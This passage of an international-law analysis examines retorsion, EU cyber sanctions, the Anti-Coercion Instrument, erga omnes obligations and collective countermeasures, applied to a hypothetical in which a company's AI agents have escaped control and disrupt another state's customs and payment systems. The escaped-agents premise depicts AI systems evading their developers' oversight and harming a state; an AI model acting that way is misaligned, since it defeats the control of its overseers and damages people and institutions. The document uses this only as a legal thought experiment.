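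Politics affects which companies end up on such lists. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A state that uses retorsion may make that choice because it has no duty to treat similar companies alike unless a treaty requires it.

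China's response to another American list shows how governments can retaliate without invoking countermeasures. In June 2026 the United States named Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and other firms as "Chinese military companies", as Frontado (2026) reports in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*. Two weeks later, China barred exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry calling the ban a response to the American listing. But the ministry based the ban on China's Export Control Law, national security and non-proliferation commitments, and did not allege that the United States had broken international law.

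For B, the weakness of chip controls is that the agents already have 20,000 chips, which an export ban does not switch off. Controls could stop the company from expanding or replacing failed hardware, but this would take months to matter. Even the American remote access rule gives data centers that already serve restricted customers 90 days to obtain a licence.

### The EU's cyber sanctions

The EU has a standing system for sanctioning people and organizations over cyberattacks, which lets it freeze their assets and ban them from entering the EU. According to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*, an attack must be significant and pose an external threat to the EU or its members, although the EU may also respond to attacks on other countries or international organizations. The sanctions covered 19 people and seven organizations when the Council of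 the EU, which represents the member governments, renewed them for another year in May 2026. Eight countries outside the EU, including Albania and Iceland, said they would apply the renewed sanctions too, according to The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions*.

The EU has sanctioned suppliers as well as attackers. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities* reports that in March 2026 the EU listed a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, for providing products allegedly used to compromise more than 65,000 devices in 2022 and 2023. It also listed the Iranian company Emennet Pasargad and Anxun, a Chinese firm accused of selling hacking services, along with Anxun's two co-founders. An earlier round of sanctions was the first to cover criminals who used ransomware against essential services such as health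 care and banking, according to EU Reporter's *Cyber Security*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that in July 2026 the EU sanctioned nine Russians and four organizations for cyberattacks and other hostile activities.

The EU does not present these sanctions as countermeasures. In the 2019 decision that created the sanctions regime, the Council distinguished sanctions on individuals from holding a state responsible for an attack. The EU can therefore sanction a Russian hacker without proving that the hacker worked for Russia. Travel bans are ordinary retorsion, but asset freezes could in some cases conflict with an investment treaty, and the EU would then need a further justification.

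A similar system would let B act against the company without first establishing a breach by A. B could freeze the company's bank accounts in B and bar its executives from entering. However, the listings above mostly concern deliberate hacking or those who supplied the means for it. A company whose agents escaped could argue that it was careless but did not carry out an attack, so B's law would need to cover serious negligence. These measures would put pressure on the company, which may be enough if its engineers can stop the agents, but they would give A's government little direct reason to order a shutdown.

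### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU, by contrast, relies openly on the law of countermeasures in its Anti-Coercion Instrument. The instrument, which took effect in December 2023, allows the EU to respond when another state uses trade or investment measures to force a decision on the EU or one of its members. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) cites Article 22 and Articles 49 to 53 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 8(4), the EU may decline to perform an obligation to the other state only insofar as the coercion is an internationally wrongful act. Otherwise, its measures must be consistent with its obligations.

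The EU could restrict trade in goods and services, investment, access to financial markets and public contracts, or the protection of intellectual property. Euronews (2026) described these measures in January 2026, during a dispute over American tariff threats concerning Greenland.

EU measures may "not exceed the level of injury to the Union", which is a stricter limit than custom requires, since Article 51 sets no such ceiling. The rules on urgency also differ. In urgent cases, Article 52 waives the offer to negotiate but not the demand. The EU regulation lets the Commission, the EU's executive, omit the final demand and the notice if that is necessary to keep its measures effective, but it has no such exception for the offer to negotiate. This difference has little practical effect, because the Commission must have demanded an end to the coercion at an earlier stage.

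The instrument would not cover the invented case if B were an EU member, because A has failed to control a company but has not used trade to force a decision on anyone. The instrument could apply if A threatened to cut off chip supplies unless the EU repealed a safety rule for AI. Even then, the EU could single out a company only if it had close links to A's government, such as majority ownership or special privileges.

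The EU does not appear to have imposed any measures under the instrument. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the obstacle is political because member states have to agree to use it. A large majority of them must first find that coercion has taken place. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper from November 2026, counts 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest episode affected seven states, but a finding needs the votes of at least 15. The paper proposes letting the Commission make the finding while member states control the response. Its diagnosis is plausible, since unharmed states have reason to fear retaliation, but the count alone does not show how those states would have voted.

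The procedure is also slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine the facts and the Council up to ten weeks to decide. The Commission may then take six months to assess whether to respond and delay the measures by another three. If every stage ran to its limit, the process would take about 15 months. At $40 million a day, B would lose more than $18 billion in that time.

The Commission plans to propose a faster trade instrument on 9 December 2026. According to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026), the instrument is expected to allow limits on market access before an investigation is complete. It mainly targets unfair competition, so it might not help in an AI emergency. If the EU needed to justify a measure as a countermeasure, acting before the facts were clear would also increase the risk of error.

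### Whether pressure works in time

Researchers disagree about how often sanctions change a government's conduct. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and three colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 percent of the episodes they studied, and in about half of those that sought a modest change of policy. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape had reviewed an earlier version of their data, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only 5 of the successes. He thought that military force or other causes explained many of the rest. Switching off one data center is a modest demand, so B's chances may be better than the average. But few of these cases resemble a dispute in which each day of delay matters.

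Individual cases suggest that results take weeks at best. In the 1978 air route dispute, the two governments agreed on arbitration six weeks after the American order against Air France, perhaps because the order's deadline was so close. Iran released the American hostages in January 1981, 14 months after the freeze on its assets, under a settlement that also covered the assets.

More recent trade pressure has brought partial results. In October 2026 China agreed to limit its exports of hybrid cars to the EU. Zurstrassen and Schaupp credit the agreement to talks backed by credible leverage, but add that it left the larger trade imbalances untouched.

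Chip controls have had clearer effects on companies than on governments. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers struggling with the new American restrictions. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China despite the controls. None of this shows that China's government has changed its policy, and the rule is only weeks old.

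B can impose some measures within hours, such as expelling diplomats or freezing accounts, but they don't work until A feels the effects and decides to give way. Refusing cloud services is the main exception, because it immediately stops any copies of the agents running on a provider's servers in B, whatever A decides.

B could shorten the delay by preparing its measures in advance and telling A exactly what would end them. Complying would cost A $5 million a day, so sanctions that cost A $10 million a day would give it a financial reason to disconnect the data center. That is also far less than the $40 million B loses each day, which would help B defend any sanctions that had to qualify as countermeasures. But a tariff costs A little until its exporters start losing orders, and a government may accept losses for weeks to avoid appearing to give in. B would have to protect its customs and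 payment systems in the meantime.

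## Breaches of duties owed to all states

B would have more leverage over A if other states, such as C, joined in. C can always use retorsion. But C probably needs an excuse to disconnect A's data center, and A has not injured C. C's best argument would be that A broke a duty it owed to every state.

### The Barcelona Traction judgment

The International Court of Justice described duties owed to all states in a 1970 judgment, though its decision did not depend on them. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain over the losses of Belgian shareholders. The Court rejected the claim because any rights Spain had violated belonged to the company, and normally only Canada could bring a claim on its behalf.

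The Court contrasted duties a state owes to another state with duties it owes to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call the second kind obligations erga omnes, Latin for "toward all". The Court called them "the concern of all states". Its examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. Dias adds self-determination and most of humanitarian law.

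Many lawyers saw the passage as a correction of a decision the Court had made four years earlier. It had dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia brought over apartheid in South West Africa, now Namibia, because neither state had a legal right of its own at stake.

States can also create such duties among themselves through a treaty that protects a collective interest. Each party owes these duties, known as obligations erga omnes partes, to all the others. Dias explains that the parties, however few, decide what that interest is. Her examples include treaties on the environment, regional security and nuclear materials.

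The Court has let states sue on this basis without showing injury. In 2012 it held that Belgium could demand that Senegal prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, under the Convention against Torture. In 2022 it allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya. Neither case concerned what a non-injured state may do outside court.

### What Article 48 lets a non-injured state demand

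Under Article 42, a state is injured if the wrongdoer breached a duty owed to that state individually. If the wrongdoer owed the duty to a group of states or to all states, a state is injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of every other state to which the wrongdoer owed the duty. The International Law Commission gave the example of illegal pollution of the high seas that washes up on one country's beaches. The pollution specially affects that country, even though every state may have an interest in the high seas.

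Article 48 covers the states that are not injured but still have a legal interest in the duty. Such a state may demand that the wrongdoer:

- stop the breach and, if necessary, give assurances that it will not happen again;
- make reparation to the injured state or to the people whom the duty protects.

When a state breaches a duty owed to all states, a state that the breach has not injured may not claim compensation for itself. Suppose the government of state A used AI agents to help commit genocide against a minority in A. Another state, C, could demand that A stop and compensate the survivors, even though neither C nor any other state outside A had suffered any damage.

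A right to make demands does not include a right to take countermeasures, which Article 49 gives only to an injured state. As Dias points out, a legal interest in a duty does not automatically entitle a state to enforce it through countermeasures. If C has a similar right, it must come from custom, which requires general practice that states accept as law.

### How Article 54 came to say "lawful measures"

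The Commission nearly recognized such a right. Its 2000 draft would have let any state take countermeasures in response to a serious breach of an essential obligation erga omnes. It also covered action at the injured state's request.

Many governments hesitated or objected when they discussed the draft at the United Nations. According to Dias, some, including Greece, Iran and Mexico, feared that states would bypass the Security Council. Others, such as the United Kingdom, Singapore and Israel, warned of the danger to treaty relations or the difficulty of keeping the response proportionate. Another objection was that the concept of obligations erga omnes was too vague, so powerful states could abuse it. The draft's supporters included the Nordic countries, New Zealand, Chile and Costa Rica.

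The Commission then removed the right. The final Article 54 preserves whatever right a state covered by Article 48 has to take "lawful measures" to end the breach and obtain reparation for the victims. Those measures certainly include retorsion, which is lawful anyway. They include third-party countermeasures only if custom permits them, a question the Commission deliberately left open.

The Commission had found only six instances of possible third-party countermeasures, and described the practice as "limited and rather embryonic". The evidence was also hard to interpret. In one instance, during the Kosovo crisis in 1998, Britain banned flights by Yugoslavia's national airline without giving the year's notice that the two countries' aviation agreement required. The British government said that President Slobodan Milošević had forfeited the right to insist on notice because of his human rights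 record. But it relied on "moral and political grounds", not on a legal right to take countermeasures.

### The argument that custom has changed

The international lawyer Martin Dawidowicz argued in a 2017 book that custom now permits third-party countermeasures. He collected many examples of states taking measures against governments that had not injured them. The states seldom explained these measures in legal terms, but he argued that their legal beliefs can be inferred from their actions, as the International Court of Justice has sometimes done. Delerue also cites Oona Hathaway, Maggie Mills and Thomas Poston as supporting the view that custom has changed.

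Russell Buchan, in a 2024 chapter on cyber countermeasures, doubts that the practice shows the necessary belief. A government that thinks freezing another state's assets breaches no duty does not believe it is exercising a right to take countermeasures, even if it is wrong about the law. Dias largely agrees but accepts that conduct can sometimes reveal a legal belief. If a state identifies an earlier breach, demands that it end and offers no other legal basis for its response, it may be reasonable to infer that the state is taking a countermeasure.

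Libya provides weaker evidence than it first appears to. On 25 February 2011, the United States froze the assets of the Libyan government and its central bank in response to Muammar Gaddafi's attacks on protesters. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions the next day but did not add the central bank until 17 March, so the United States acted against the bank without the Council's authority for almost three weeks. But American officials hold that a foreign state's immunity protects its property from courts and not from government orders, which would mean the freeze did not need to be justified as a countermeasure.

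The Security Council never authorized general sanctions against Syria, because Russia and China blocked action. The EU, the United States, Turkey, Japan and others froze assets and restricted trade or flights in response to the Assad government's abuses. Dias notes that many of the trade restrictions may have been retorsion, because Syria was not a member of the World Trade Organization. The EU's partial suspension of its 1977 cooperation agreement with Syria is better evidence of countermeasures, because the EU owed Syria duties under that agreement.

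States have taken the most extensive measures against Russia and its ally Belarus. Norway suspended a road transport agreement with Belarus. Poland stopped performing parts of a European arms control treaty toward Belarus because of Belarus's role in the invasion of Ukraine. These measures are harder to explain as merely unfriendly conduct because Norway and Poland set aside specific treaty duties.

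European institutions have also come close to claiming a right to take third-party countermeasures. The EU's diplomatic service concluded in a 2022 paper that international law permits them and that the sanctions against Russia qualify. The Council of the EU then added a passage to its sanctions decision linking the measures to Russia's violation of the ban on the use of force. An Italian administrative court went further and called the sanctions "real countermeasures".

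But these institutions do not speak for every EU government, and France has denied that the sanctions are countermeasures. The United States mentioned "lawful countermeasures" when it suspended its obligations under the arms control treaty in 2023, but gave a fundamental change of circumstances as the legal basis. As a party to the treaty, it might also have considered itself injured by Russia's earlier breaches.

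Governments also disagree in their general statements. Poland was among the hesitant states in 2000, but said in 2022 that custom had changed over two decades to support countermeasures in the general interest. Ireland accepts them in limited circumstances, especially after violations of peremptory norms. Canada has not found enough state practice to support collective countermeasures in cyberspace, and Russia, China, Iran and Brazil continue to object to countermeasures by states that are not directly injured.

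Dias concludes that the evidence is still insufficient but that the law seems to be moving toward permitting third-party countermeasures. This reading is more convincing because a new rule would let many states set aside duties they owe to the target, and ambiguous conduct by a mostly Western group should not be enough to establish such a rule. Dawidowicz's argument is still credible enough that a government accused of a grave breach could not dismiss these countermeasures as plainly unlawful.

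### Russia's frozen central bank assets

Russia's frozen reserves are the largest test of these arguments. Euroclear, a Belgian clearing house, held about €204 billion of them at the end of September, according to ABC News' *EU proposes fresh $49 billion loan for Ukraine as war costs mount* (2026). Russia's invasion injured Ukraine, not the EU as a whole, so if the freeze breaches Russia's immunity, the EU's most obvious defence is that the freeze is a third-party countermeasure.

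The EU has used the earnings from the assets without taking the assets themselves. Euroclear estimates that it has paid the EU about €8 billion in windfall profits. Firestone (2026) argues in an opinion article, *Belgium’s ‘Golden Goose’ Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, that the cash generated by sanctions does not belong to Russia. If that is right, spending it does not breach a duty to Russia and is not evidence for third-party countermeasures.

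Spending the reserves themselves would be different. Late in 2025, EU governments shelved a plan to use them and agreed on a €90 billion loan to Ukraine instead. The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026) reports that Belgium feared the financial consequences and doubted that other members would share the risk. The European Commission has since returned to the idea. One option would move about €200 billion into a separate entity, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026).

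For now, the EU is trying to borrow more money. On 18 November 2026 the Commission proposed another loan of €45 billion, partly serviced by interest from Russia's frozen assets. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the assets themselves might go toward repaying EU loans for Ukraine (Коммерсантъ, *Фон дер Ляйен снова призвала к изъятию активов РФ для погашения кредита*, 2026). But the EU's ambassador in Kyiv said that bringing them into talks on the next EU budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026). EU leaders failed to agree on the new loan at a summit on 27 November and plan to discuss it again in mid-December (Eyal, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026).

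Supporters of taking the reserves can rely on Article 48, which lets a non-injured state demand that Russia compensate Ukraine. Delerue describes a related argument that, because Russia breached obligations erga omnes, other states may take countermeasures to compel it to pay. Firestone thinks the only legal way to take Russia's money is to transfer it toward the reparations Russia owes. But a right to demand payment does not include a right to collect it, so a government that transfers the reserves to Ukraine needs both a third-party right to take countermeasures and the broad reading of "induce", under which it may bring about the result that Russia owed. It must also answer the objection that confiscation is permanent.

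A pending lawsuit in an EU court could clarify what European governments believe about the law. Russia's central bank is challenging a ban on moving its reserves. In October the court allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to take part, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026). Dias counts court pleadings among the acts that can show a state's legal beliefs. The governments will strengthen Dawidowicz's case if they defend the ban as a countermeasure, and Buchan's if they argue that it breaches no duty.

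A September ruling, reported in Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026), is less relevant to this question because it concerns a dispute between a member state and the EU, not what the EU owes Russia.

Belgium's stated fears about taking the reserves were largely financial, so the EU's reluctance does not prove that its members think taking them would be illegal. But that reluctance gives C little encouragement, because European governments have debated the question for years in response to a war of aggression, which is a much clearer breach than A's failure to control a company.

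### Which AI-related duties A might owe to all

No state owes all others a general duty to keep AI safe, so C must identify a particular duty and show that A owes it to more than the immediate victim.

| Duty | To whom A owes it | What C could demand if A breached it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to commit aggression, with or without AI | All states | An end to the attack and reparation for the victim |
| To stop agents in A from seriously harming another state | The state whose rights they harm | Nothing, unless they harm C's own rights |
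| To protect people's lives from dangerous AI | Other parties to a human rights treaty, and arguably all states | Protection and reparation for the people at risk |
| To prevent significant harm to the climate system | All states | An end to the breach and reparation for the victims |
| To follow limits in a future AI treaty | All parties, if the treaty protects a collective interest | Compliance, if C is a party |

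Aggression is the easiest case because it does not depend on the method used. If A's armed forces used AI agents to crash aircraft across B, every state could demand that A stop. If the operation was an armed attack, B could also ask C for help in self-defence. Third-party countermeasures would be relevant if C preferred to freeze A's assets, or if the operation was a use of force but not an armed attack. A's failure to restrain a company in the invented case is not aggression.

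A grave risk to human life gives C a weaker basis for acting. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. If they are right, C could argue that A owes this duty to all states, since Dias counts human rights duties among those owed to the international community. C could also rely on the danger such AI poses to people in A itself, since A cannot say that they are outside its jurisdiction.

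C would still have to prove a breach. Even then, it could only make demands unless custom also allows third-party countermeasures.

### The 2025 climate opinion

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, which includes regulating emissions by private companies. It also said that states owe this duty to all other states, and owe their duties under the main climate treaties to all parties to those treaties. A non-injured state may therefore demand an end to a breach and reparation for the victims. The opinion does not bind states, and the Court did not endorse countermeasures by non-injured states.

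Parts of this reasoning fit AI well. With both climate change and AI, private companies can cause serious harm abroad, and the host state has a duty of due diligence. Both dangers may be irreversible. The Court called climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions", and Druzin and colleagues make a similar claim about the most extreme risks from AI.

However, the Court's main reason for treating the duty as one owed to all states was their common interest in protecting global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas, not the size of the danger. No state owns the atmosphere, and emissions from one country mix with those from every other. B's customs network, by contrast, is in B, and the agents that disrupt it harm an identifiable state. Their effect is more like pollution of a river that flows from A into B than like climate change.

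The Court could also rely on a strong scientific consensus about climate change and on treaties with almost universal membership that describe it as a common concern of humankind. There is no comparable treaty or scientific consensus on dangerous AI. C might first have to show that A has a duty of due diligence in cyberspace before arguing that A owes that duty to all states.

The opinion applies directly to greenhouse gases from the power plants that supply A's data center, but that does not help C stop the agents. The analogy is stronger if an AI system threatens something that all states share. If escaped agents were about to damage many satellites and fill a widely used orbit with debris, C could argue that states have a common interest in outer space, which no state may claim as its territory. The argument is harder to make about agents that spread through computers around the world,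 because although all states benefit from a working internet, its cables and servers are mostly in the territory of individual states.

### When only B suffers harm

If the agents disrupt only B's customs and payment systems, A's due diligence duty is owed to B. C is neither an injured state under Article 42 nor a state with a collective interest under Article 48. C may vote against A in international organizations, cut off any help it has no duty to provide, and urge A to act, but it may not disconnect the data center on the ground that A has breached a duty owed to all.

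C might suffer indirectly if, for example, its exporters lost $3 million a day because their goods were stuck at B's border. In Barcelona Traction, the Court accepted that the shareholders' losses were real but distinguished harm to their interests from a violation of their rights. Likewise, the exporters' losses from A's failure to protect B's systems would not by themselves mean that A had breached a duty to C. C's position would change if the agents entered its own customs system and A ignored C's request to stop them.

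The size of B's losses does not by itself change which states A owes the duty to, even if C argues that losses so large concern every state. A disruption costing $40 million a day may be a grave breach of A's duty to B and still be a dispute only between A and B. Whether B can ask C to act on its behalf is a separate question.

### When the system threatens every state

Now suppose the agents spread to payment systems in 150 states, including C, and each state loses $2 million a day. If A knows about the agents and unreasonably refuses to stop them, it breaches its due diligence duty to each affected state. C is now injured itself, so it can take countermeasures without a third-party right if it meets the other conditions.

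The position is less clear if the agents threaten every state but have not yet harmed any. A may not have breached its duty of prevention, because a breach normally occurs only when the harm does. If A has already broken a duty owed to all states, such as a duty to regulate extreme risks, C still has to show that the breach specially affects it, which is difficult when every state is equally exposed. As a result, each state may have a weaker claim to be injured when a danger threatens the whole world than when a smaller danger threatens it alone.

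C could reply that a threat to its survival specially affects it even if other states face the same threat. This argument has some force, since it would be odd if A could escape countermeasures by endangering everyone equally. But it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's explanation that a specially affected state must be affected differently from the other states to which the duty is owed. C might have to rely on necessity instead.

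A treaty could avoid the problem. The Commission gave the example of disarmament treaties, under which each party's restraint depends on the restraint of all the others. A party that builds forbidden weapons radically changes the position of the rest, so each of them is injured. A ban on training certain AI systems might work the same way if each party accepted it only because its rivals did.

Proportionality is simpler when each state acts for its own injury. In the case with 150 affected states, C would compare its response with its own loss of $2 million a day and the gravity of A's breach. C might still justify a disconnection that costs A $5 million a day, because A is knowingly leaving essential systems exposed. If every state could instead act for the whole group, each might cite the total losses of $300 million a day to justify its own measures, which together could cost A $45 billion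 a day. The Articles contain no procedure for dividing the response among the states, so they would have to coordinate it themselves.

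## Countermeasures on behalf of an injured state

When the agents harm only B, C cannot claim that A has breached a duty to C or to all states. But C can argue that B has a right to take countermeasures and has asked C to take them on its behalf. Such a collective countermeasure would depend on B's request, whatever kind of duty A had breached.

Governments began to disagree about this publicly in 2019. On 29 May, Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, told a conference run by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn that Estonia was "furthering the position" that states without a direct injury may use countermeasures to support the victim of a malicious cyber operation. France's defence ministry took the opposite view in a paper on international law in cyberspace, published on 9 September. It wrote that collective countermeasures "are not authorised", so France could not take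 them in response to a violation of another state's rights.

Delerue thinks the two positions were closer than they looked. Kaljulaid seemed to be asking for the law to change, which suggests she did not think it already allowed collective countermeasures. The gap widened in 2021, when Estonia wrote in a UN collection of national positions that retorsion, countermeasures and self-defence "can be either individual or collective", as if the right already existed. France repeated its refusal at the UN the same year.

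### Eleven national positions

By June 2025, 33 states had published their views on international law in cyberspace, and Delerue found that eleven of them had commented on countermeasures by non-injured states. Some of the eleven discuss collective countermeasures, while others discuss third-party countermeasures, which are allowed only when a state has breached a duty owed to all states or to all parties to a treaty.

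| State | Date | Position | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | May 2019, July 2021 | Argued for collective countermeasures, then treated them as lawful | States need an option when diplomacy is not enough and force would be unlawful |
| France | September 2019, December 2021 | Collective countermeasures not allowed | Only the victim may take countermeasures |
| New Zealand | December 2020 | Open to collective countermeasures in limited circumstances | All states benefit from compliance, and victims may be weaker than attackers |
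| Canada | April 2022 | Collective countermeasures not allowed so far, but assistance is possible | Too little practice, and too little evidence that states accept such a rule |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Unclear; invites states to consider how the law could accommodate requests for help | Some states cannot respond effectively alone |
| Poland | December 2022 | Third-party countermeasures allowed | Custom has changed over two decades |
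| Denmark | July 2023 | Unsettled; sees room for a joint response to the breach of a duty owed to all | Practice has not settled the question |
| Ireland | July 2023 | "Third party or collective" countermeasures allowed in limited circumstances | Practice since 2001; some states lack the technology to respond alone |
| Costa Rica | July 2023 | Both kinds allowed | Cites Articles 48 and 54 |
| Austria | April 2024 | Third-party countermeasures allowed, especially if the victim asks | The breach concerns a duty owed to all |
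| Colombia | February 2025 | Third-party countermeasures allowed | The breach concerns a duty owed to all |

Delerue counts Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland as clearly supporting some form of countermeasure by non-injured states, but three of these positions do not help C. Austria, Colombia and Poland discuss only third-party countermeasures, which respond to breaches of duties owed to all states, and A owes its due diligence duty to B alone. Austria uses the word "collective" for these countermeasures and adds that cyber activities would rarely breach a duty owed to all. Only Costa Rica and Estonia clearly accept collective countermeasures on behalf of an injured state, and Ireland may do so.

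Specialists read the statements differently. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others*, list France and Canada among the states that reject third-party countermeasures, whereas Delerue thinks the two governments were discussing only collective ones. He suspects the confusion arose because Estonia and others wanted weaker states to be able to call on allies, and lawyers then looked for support in the International Law Commission's work, which dealt with third-party countermeasures.

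The African Union's common position of January 2024 does not mention countermeasures, and the EU's declaration of November 2024 does not address countermeasures by non-injured states. The six EU members among the eleven states disagree with one another. None of the eleven is in Africa or Asia, so their statements are weak evidence of what states in general accept as law.

### What the Nicaragua judgment decided

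The International Court of Justice came closest to answering whether a state may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured state in 1986. The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked oil facilities and funded the Contra rebels. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua. The Court rejected collective self-defence because Nicaragua's conduct did not amount to an armed attack, and because none of the three had asked for help in time. El Salvador did ask, but up to three years after the United States had used force.

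In paragraph 248, the Court considered whether countermeasures could justify the American conduct instead, and in paragraph 249 it held that they could not. Nicaragua's acts could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by the victims themselves. The Court said those acts did not entitle the United States, as a third state, to take countermeasures, and "particularly could not justify intervention involving the use of force".

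*Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) reads this passage narrowly. The United States had used force, and no victim had clearly asked it to take countermeasures, so the Court did not need to decide whether a state may give peaceful help that the victim has requested. Delerue notes that James Crawford also thought the Court might have reached a different conclusion if the victims had asked for assistance.

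But the wording is less favourable to C than this reading suggests. If acts "particularly" cannot justify force, they presumably cannot justify milder countermeasures by a third state either. In paragraph 210, the Court had raised the idea that a third state might intervene under "some right analogous to the right of collective self-defence". Schmitt and Watts treat this as a curious aside that leaves room for their view, but paragraph 249 is more naturally read as the Court's rejection of that idea.

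The judgment does not clearly prohibit peaceful help at the victim's request, because the case before the Court did not involve such help. B and C could try to distinguish their case from it, but they could not cite it as support. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts considered collective countermeasures unlawful, partly because of paragraph 249 of the judgment. A minority would allow them if the injured state asks.

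### Why weaker states want allies to act

Estonia's interest in the question is understandable, because floods of traffic hit the websites and servers of its government, banks and media from 27 April to 18 May 2007. Estonia accused Russia. The attacks probably did not amount to an armed attack, so Estonia could not have called on NATO to defend it. Delerue considers this a good example of when a state might want a collective countermeasure.

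In theory, every injured state has the same right to take countermeasures, but some lack the means. A small country may have no foreign government assets to freeze and no way into the network that is attacking it. Even a country with skilled hackers may not know of a weakness in the system it needs to reach. Jackson and Paddeu describe this inability as a second injustice on top of the original wrong. B, for example, has a right to disconnect the data center but no way to do it.

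Refusing to help B may also encourage it to exaggerate. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen warn that a victim with weak cyber capabilities may label an operation an armed attack so it can respond with conventional force. Schmitt and Watts, who quote them, add that other states could then also use force in collective self-defence. If B called the failure of its payment system an armed attack, C might claim a right to bomb the data center, which would be far worse than disconnecting it.

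Schmitt and Watts conclude that collective cyber countermeasures are lawful. Schmitt argued the opposite in 2014, but says he changed his mind because of growing threats and discussions with officials in many countries. They accept that states have not created a new customary rule, since cyber operations are mostly secret and few governments had stated a position. They argue instead that the existing rule is ambiguous, and that a state may interpret an ambiguous rule in good faith according to its purpose. In their view, countermeasures exist to let states protect their rights and to keep the international system stable. They also cite the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff as a supporter of collective countermeasures.

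This argument gives too much weight to the absence of a clear prohibition. C already owes A a duty not to interfere with A's territory, and it needs an excuse for breaching that duty. Article 49 gives that excuse to an injured state. If it is unclear whether other states have the same excuse, C has not shown that it does.

### The comparison with collective self-defence

If A's armed forces attacked B, C could use force against A at B's request. Supporters of collective countermeasures find it strange that C is not allowed to help B with a shutdown command when A commits a less serious wrong.

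Jackson and Paddeu think the comparison with collective self-defence fails because the request has a different legal effect in each case. Every state owes the ban on force to all other states, so C has a legal interest of its own when A attacks B. The UN Charter also expressly recognizes collective self-defence. The requirement that B request help limits C's right, because C may not defend a state that does not want its help. In a collective countermeasure, B's request would have to give C a right it did not already have.

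Jackson and Paddeu give an example from contract law. If X breaks a contract with Y, Y may have a remedy against X, but Y cannot allow Z to break a separate contract with X. In the same way, an injured state cannot release a third state from the third state's own duties to the wrongdoing state. They call countermeasures taken on an injured state's behalf "proxy countermeasures" and find no basis for them in current law.

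They also consider whether C could act as B's agent, so that the law would treat C's conduct as B's. In 1940 the lawyer Angelo Sereni found that states had sometimes let other states act for them, for example to protect their citizens abroad. But he thought third states had to receive notice of such an arrangement and could then choose whether to recognize it. A would have no reason to recognize an arrangement directed against itself.

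The comparison still has some force as an argument for changing the law, because states could decide that peaceful help after a lesser wrong is no more dangerous than armed help after a grave one. But it does not show that the law already allows such peaceful help.

### Escalation, abuse and thin practice

Restricting countermeasures to the injured state keeps disputes small. If a third state joins in, the target state may retaliate against it, and the third state's allies may then join too. The danger is greater in cyberspace, where a state may have to act quickly and may blame the wrong government.

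Powerful states could also use other countries' injuries as a pretext. If C competes with A in AI, B's request would give C a legal reason to enter a rival's data center, where it might learn about A's models as well as stop the agents. A small state that depends on C for its security might find it hard to refuse if C suggested making a request.

A right to receive help would not guarantee that anyone provides it. The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi warned in 2002 that powerful states with no duty to act could enforce the rules they liked and ignore other violations. A third state might help an injured state because the host state is its rival, but do nothing for another country harmed by AI agents from a friendly state. For weak states, such selective enforcement would sometimes be better than none and sometimes worse, since they have historically been the main targets of reprisals.

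Jackson and Paddeu looked for cases in which a state with no legal interest of its own took countermeasures on behalf of another state, and examined two possible examples.

The first example is from 1980, when the nine members of the European Economic Community announced sanctions on Iran over the American hostages in Tehran. They banned new export contracts, cut embassy staff and brought back visa requirements. But these measures may not have breached any duty to Iran, and the hostage-taking probably violated duties that Iran owed to all states.

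The second concerns the damages that Albania failed to pay Britain after the Corfu Channel case. Britain, France and the United States controlled Albanian gold that Germany had looted from Rome in 1943. They agreed, subject to conditions, that Britain could have it. The lawyer Michael Akehurst called this a clear case of reprisals by third states. Jackson and Paddeu reply that Britain relied on the importance of obeying the Court's judgments, which it presented as every country's concern. Britain also never asked its allies to confiscate other Albanian assets on their territory. B has no judgment against A, so even a generous reading of the episode would not help C much.

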